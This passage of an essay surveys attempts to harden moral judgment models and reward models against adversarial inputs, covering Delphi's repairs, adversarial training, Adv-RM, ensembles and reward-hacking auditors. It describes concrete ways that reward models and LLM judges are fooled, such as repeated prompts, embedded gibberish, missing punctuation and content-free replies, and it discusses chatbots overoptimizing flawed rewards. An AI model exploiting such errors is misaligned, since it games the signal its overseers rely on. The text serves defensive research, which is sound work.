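The same errors matter much less for an imitator, or for an agent that resembles value-child. Gibberish that a reward model overrates does not endanger an agent that never looks for it, unless someone else supplies it. Errors that took hardly any search to find, such as Delphi's approval of drunk driving when it "hurts no-one", are more worrying for these agents. If an agent's own values gave excuses that much weight, it would meet such excuses in ordinary life, accept them, and see no mistake to correct.

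## Attempts to make value models harder to fool

An agent that had learned to be swayed by excuses, as Delphi is, would not recognize this as a flaw, so its developers would have to find and remove it. Researchers have tried to repair both moral judgment models and reward models. Known mistakes are fairly easy to correct, but it is much harder to make a model withstand an adaptive attack, in which the attacker searches the repaired model for new mistakes.

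### Delphi's repairs

Jiang and colleagues made two improved versions of Delphi. For Delphi+, they took 78,131 queries from the public demo, about 59,000 of which concerned gender, race or another social identity. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if it was wrong. The researchers then trained a new model on these judgments and the Norm Bank.

Delphi+ rejected 0.7% of the 8,094 statements about human rights (about 57), compared with 1.3% (about 105) for Delphi. When the statements said "should have", Delphi+ rejected 0.1% and Delphi 0.2%. This test measures prejudice and includes no weak excuses for crimes, so it can't establish whether such excuses still fool Delphi+. The list of statements was also fixed, so the test involved no adaptive attack.

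Delphi-Hybrid keeps the original Delphi but checks its verdict on a query against other verdicts. GPT-3 paraphrases the query, and a parser splits it into a main act and accompanying details, such as a purpose. Delphi rates the query, the paraphrases and the parts. Another program infers likely causes and effects of the act, and software uses these to apply ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. Each verdict is positive, neutral or negative.

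Some of these verdicts will conflict. The system decides which to keep by maximizing:

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. The second sum covers the conflicting pairs, and xᵢⱼ is 1 unless the system keeps both verdicts in the pair. Delphi's verdicts on the whole query and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the parts and those from the moral rules have a weight of 1. Dropping a verdict of weight 3 therefore subtracts 3 points and adds one for each kept verdict that conflicts with it, so it raises the total only if there are at least four such conflicts. The final answer is the majority verdict among those kept.

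Jiang and colleagues show how this works for "mass genocide for greater good". Delphi classed the phrase as neutral, meaning up to the individual. But it classed "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" and mass genocide alone as negative, and achieving a greater good as positive. The system also applied three of its principles in two ways each, and all six results were negative. In total, nine of the eleven verdicts were negative, and so was the final answer. A simple majority vote would have given the same answer, so the optimization matters more in closer cases.

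Delphi's original mistake was a verdict flip, since it disappeared when GPT-3 reworded the phrase. Checking paraphrases works well against mistakes of this kind. If an excuse fooled Delphi in every wording, only the rules and the separate judgments of the description's parts could outweigh it. But judging the parts separately can also count against good excuses. For example, Delphi judges that killing a bear is wrong, but that killing one to save a child isn't. The system has a rule for such cases, which makes the verdict neutral if the description implies protecting life more strongly than it implies killing.

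The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the demo and 2.0% less accurate on a sample of the Norm Bank. If these are percentage points, the hybrid makes fewer mistakes than Delphi overall only when more than about 35% of queries are difficult. It may still be the better model below that level, since approving of genocide is a much worse mistake than misjudging someone's manners.

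But users had written the difficult queries to fool the original Delphi, and Jiang and colleagues report no attack on the hybrid itself. An attacker who knew how the hybrid worked could look for euphemisms that don't trigger its rules, such as the slogan about "a future for white children".

A similar method can combine the opinions of a crowd. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) treats online comments about a quarrel as weighted testimony and uses a logic solver to discard inconsistent ones. Across 600 heated cases, the method overturned 62% of the popularity-based verdicts, and its results agreed with independent human evaluation 86% of the time. Those figures don't measure resistance to an attacker, who might post comments designed to pass the filter.

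### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training makes attacks part of the training itself. Zack Davis, in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, presents a version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed for images:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker picks δ, a change to the image no larger than ε, to make the loss as high as possible. The developer picks θ to make this worst loss as low as possible, so this is called a minimax problem. If a network has a loss of 0.1 on a photograph and 3 on the worst slightly altered copy, adversarial training is meant to reduce the 3 instead of the 0.1 that ordinary training targets.

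No program can try every δ, so Madry and colleagues changed the image in whatever direction raised the loss, pulled it back if the total change exceeded ε, and repeated this several times. Because they reran this search as the network improved, the network trained against attacks adapted to it.

When Madry and colleagues attacked a handwriting classifier trained this way, small changes rarely fooled it. Larger changes did, but people could understand them, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4 or a 7.

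Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo did something similar with photographs. They trained classifiers to resist changes of up to 10 units and then attacked them with changes of up to 30. Two typical photographs are about 130 units apart. People who saw the altered pictures for less than a second tended to change their judgments as the classifiers did, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect. So the classifiers' remaining mistakes were largely ones that people also make. Davis takes this as a clue that better training may eventually remove most adversarial inputs, though he notes that some other kinds of attack still worked on Madry and colleagues' classifiers.

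Text has no obvious equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. "Killing a bear to save a child" and "killing a bear to please a child" differ by one word but deserve different verdicts. Somebody has to decide which edits an attacker may make and what the right answer is after each one. This is easier in mathematics. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a game in which a generator corrupts a correct step of reasoning and a reward model has to detect the error. The generator's reward depends on both the reward model's answer and whether the new step is actually wrong. A moral version would need an equally dependable way to tell whether a new excuse is actually bad.

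### Finding and repairing errors with Adv-RM

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found a way to do without correct labels. Their method, Adv-RM, looks for answers that one reward model likes and another strongly dislikes, and presumes that these answers are bad. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write them. The attacker's reward for an answer is:

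R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the target model's score and R₂ is the second model's, both measured in standard deviations from the average. T is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and C ensures that an answer scoring below T always earns less than one scoring above it. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12. If λ is 10, an answer that scores 1 from the target and −3 from the second model earns 31 points, while one that scores 3 from both earns −27. The attacker is therefore not rewarded for writing answers that are simply good.

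The researchers attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. They counted an attack as successful if the target model ranked the attacker's answer above another answer and the judge disagreed.

| Target model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Synonym replacement, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 19.6% |
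| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83.0% | 71% | 24% | 13.2% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 78.9% | 76% | 82% | 17.9% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation. The human judges assessed only about 50 answers per method, but they didn't know which method had produced each answer, and the gap between Adv-RM and the older attack is far too large to be due to chance.

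To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with a better-than-average ordinary answer and labelled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Chatbots trained on the repaired reward model also kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. In a test with a gold model as the judge, like the one Gao and colleagues devised, peak quality was only slightly higher, and the main gain was that quality hardly fell with further training. The repair would therefore be more useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop training than to one who stops at the right moment.

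Unlike Delphi-Hybrid's repair, this one didn't reduce ordinary accuracy, which rose slightly on RewardBench, from 83.3% to 84.0%. But it tripled the computation. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the chatbots worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar.

The researchers tested this repair against an adaptive attacker by training a new one against each new reward model. But every attacker used the same method, so when the attacks stopped succeeding, either few errors remained or the method couldn't find the ones that did. It would miss any bad answer that both reward models scored highly, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

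### Ensembles

If different models make different mistakes, several models together should be harder to fool than one. Suppose one of five reward models gives a piece of gibberish a score of 5 and the other four give it −1. The average is 0.2, so the gibberish loses to an ordinary answer that gets 1.5 from all five. Some ensembles also subtract the standard deviation of the scores to penalize disagreement, which lowers the gibberish to −2.2 and leaves the ordinary answer at 1.5. But if all five models share the error and give the gibberish 5, there is no disagreement to penalize, and the gibberish wins under either rule.

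It therefore matters whether an attack on one model also works on others. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and that attacks on each of the two Nemotron models didn't transfer to the other. This seems to support using ensembles, though part of the result follows from the method. When they attacked Nemotron-4, they used Llama-Nemotron as the second model and trained the attacker to write answers that it scored badly, so those answers naturally didn't fool it. The attacks on Llama-Nemotron are better evidence, because the second model there wasn't Nemotron-4.

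Another result favors ensembles more clearly, because it shows that some errors arise by chance in a single training run. In the test with a gold model, the two reward models had the same design and training data, and differed only in the order of that data. The attacker still found answers that the target overrated and the other model scored badly, and the gold model rated these answers as poor for all 128 test prompts.

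Other errors are much more widely shared. The nearly empty replies that Zhao and colleagues tried fooled judges from several companies. The table above may contain another example. Llama 405B recognized only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successes, while people recognized 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that these answers may also fool language models used as judges. The target and the judge are both Llama models, which might explain why this happened so often here.

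Training a chatbot on an ensemble's scores is an adaptive test, because the chatbot will learn whatever errors the members share. Bukharin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which ensembles slowed overoptimization but didn't prevent it. In their comparison, a single reward model repaired with Adv-RM did at least as well as ensembles that used the average score, with or without the penalty.

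Penalizing disagreement also adds noise to the ranking of ordinary answers. Among those answers, disagreement between two reward models had almost no relation to quality, with a correlation of −0.05. Among the attacker's answers the correlation was −0.70, so disagreement is still a good way to detect strange answers.

An ensemble of moral judgment models would be most useful if its members were trained on different people's judgments of different kinds of cases. Five copies of Delphi trained on the Norm Bank would all lack examples of genocide paired with an excuse, so the same excuse might fool them all.

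### Training against several attacks at once

A reward model that resists the attack it was trained against may still fail against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on reward models and models that rank search results. They point out that the Adv-RM researchers never tried standard attacks on the repaired models.

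Most of their training methods alter an answer slightly and add a penalty if the alteration raises its score:

penalty = max(0, s(altered) − s(original))²

If adding typos raises an answer's score from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9, but if the typos lower the score, there is no penalty. The alterations included typos, word swaps, unrelated sentences, and replacements chosen with the model's gradient. Another method shifted the vectors inside the model, much as Madry and colleagues shifted pixels.

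The attacks were much more persistent than the training. A program edited a rejected answer to try to raise its score above the preferred answer's, testing 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 in all. It chose each edit using the repaired model's scores, so the attack adapted to the repair. One version used word replacements that none of the training methods had included.

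Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often gave poor protection against others. Combining training methods worked better and also improved ordinary accuracy. Sometimes the combination protected against a given attack better than training on that attack alone. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores, which Wu and colleagues had recommended in *reWordBench*, added so little robustness that Tamber and colleagues left it out of the combination. Chatbots trained on the resulting reward models exploited them less and performed better.

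With fewer search attempts, the models looked much more robust than they were, which is a reason to distrust repairs that researchers test only briefly.

None of these searches tried to get past a detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) adds an "auditor", which estimates the probability A that a high-scoring answer is genuinely good, and trains an attacker to maximize:

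reward + λ log A − β × KL divergence

With λ at 1, an answer to which the auditor assigns a 90% probability of being genuine loses only 0.1 points, but one assigned a 1% probability loses 4.6. The attacker has to find answers that fool both the reward model and the auditor, and the KL term keeps it from producing gibberish. The sparse-autoencoder repairs described earlier did not involve such an attacker.

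### Larger models and longer reasoning

Making models larger has not reliably made them harder to fool. Adv-RM's success rate, as judged by humans, fell from 100% to 79% as the target model grew from 27 to 340 billion parameters. That is a small improvement for a model more than twelve times as large, and the three models tested also differed in training data and design. The content-free replies fooled the larger Qwen judge far more often than the smaller one.

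In theory, larger models should still help, because a network needs a more complicated boundary to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to classify only the originals correctly. This is the reasoning behind Christiano's guess that adversarial training would work with enough capacity and data. On this view, a larger model still needs adversarial training, but its size makes it possible for that training to work.

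Commenters on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discussed an image classifier with 22 billion parameters that relied on shape 87% of the time when shape and texture conflicted. People do so 96% of the time, and older networks relied much more on texture. One commenter credited scale. Another suspected that researchers had also made other changes to improve results on this benchmark. Even the more optimistic commenter thought that such models still had adversarial inputs, but that these inputs would look less weird to people.

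Longer reasoning might help a model notice that an excuse is weak, but the experiments described earlier gave mixed results. Longer reasoning reduced the effect of irrelevant passages, while reasoning and voting made the small Qwen judge easier to fool with content-free replies.

Training a model to argue about morality doesn't reliably make it harder to sway either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* calls the result "decisive but pliable" in its subtitle, because its model kept siding with whoever told the story. All these experiments used inputs prepared in advance, so they don't show how well reasoning models would resist an attacker who adapts to their reasoning. Reasoning also gives such an attacker something new to exploit, since a bad argument can lead the model to a bad verdict.

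### Patches and cures

A commenter on Davis's post objected that adversarial training only teaches a network to give less weight to certain features, without fixing the underlying problem that the network generalizes differently from people. Tamber and colleagues found that protection against one attack often fails to carry over to another, which supports this objection. The success of their combined training counts somewhat against it, as does the experiment in which the same altered photographs fooled both people and classifiers. If the classifiers had only learned to ignore a few known tricks, their remaining errors would be unlikely to resemble people's so closely.

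The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. Adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct label for every attack. With images, developers assume that a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. A powerful AI that searches for the best possible future has no such limit. Nobody can assume that a future it finds deserves the same verdict as the nearest labelled one. Developers could ask people to judge each new case, but that would be slow and expensive. The commenter also found that option "scary", because human values may have adversarial inputs too.

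Someone else doubted that robust classifiers are even possible for some categories. Whether a business plan will be profitable can depend on tiny details, so the boundary between good and bad plans may be endlessly intricate. Someone replied that there is still a fact about which plans succeed, and that failing to learn it is a limitation of current tools. Moral judgment faces the same difficulty when the verdict depends on consequences that are hard to predict. Delphi's most famous mistake, approving of genocide when it was given a cheerful justification, is nowhere near such a boundary, so this difficulty doesn't prevent fixing it.

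For clear wrongs, developers could adapt Adv-RM. They could keep the act the same, train a language model to write excuses that one moral judgment model accepts and another rejects, have people judge a sample, and retrain on their answers. People could label these cases easily, and a new attacker could test each retrained model. The method would work least well for the strange, heavily optimized plans that worried the commenter, where people are also least sure of the right answer. For those plans, developers would have to rely more on limiting the search itself, for example with a quantilizer.
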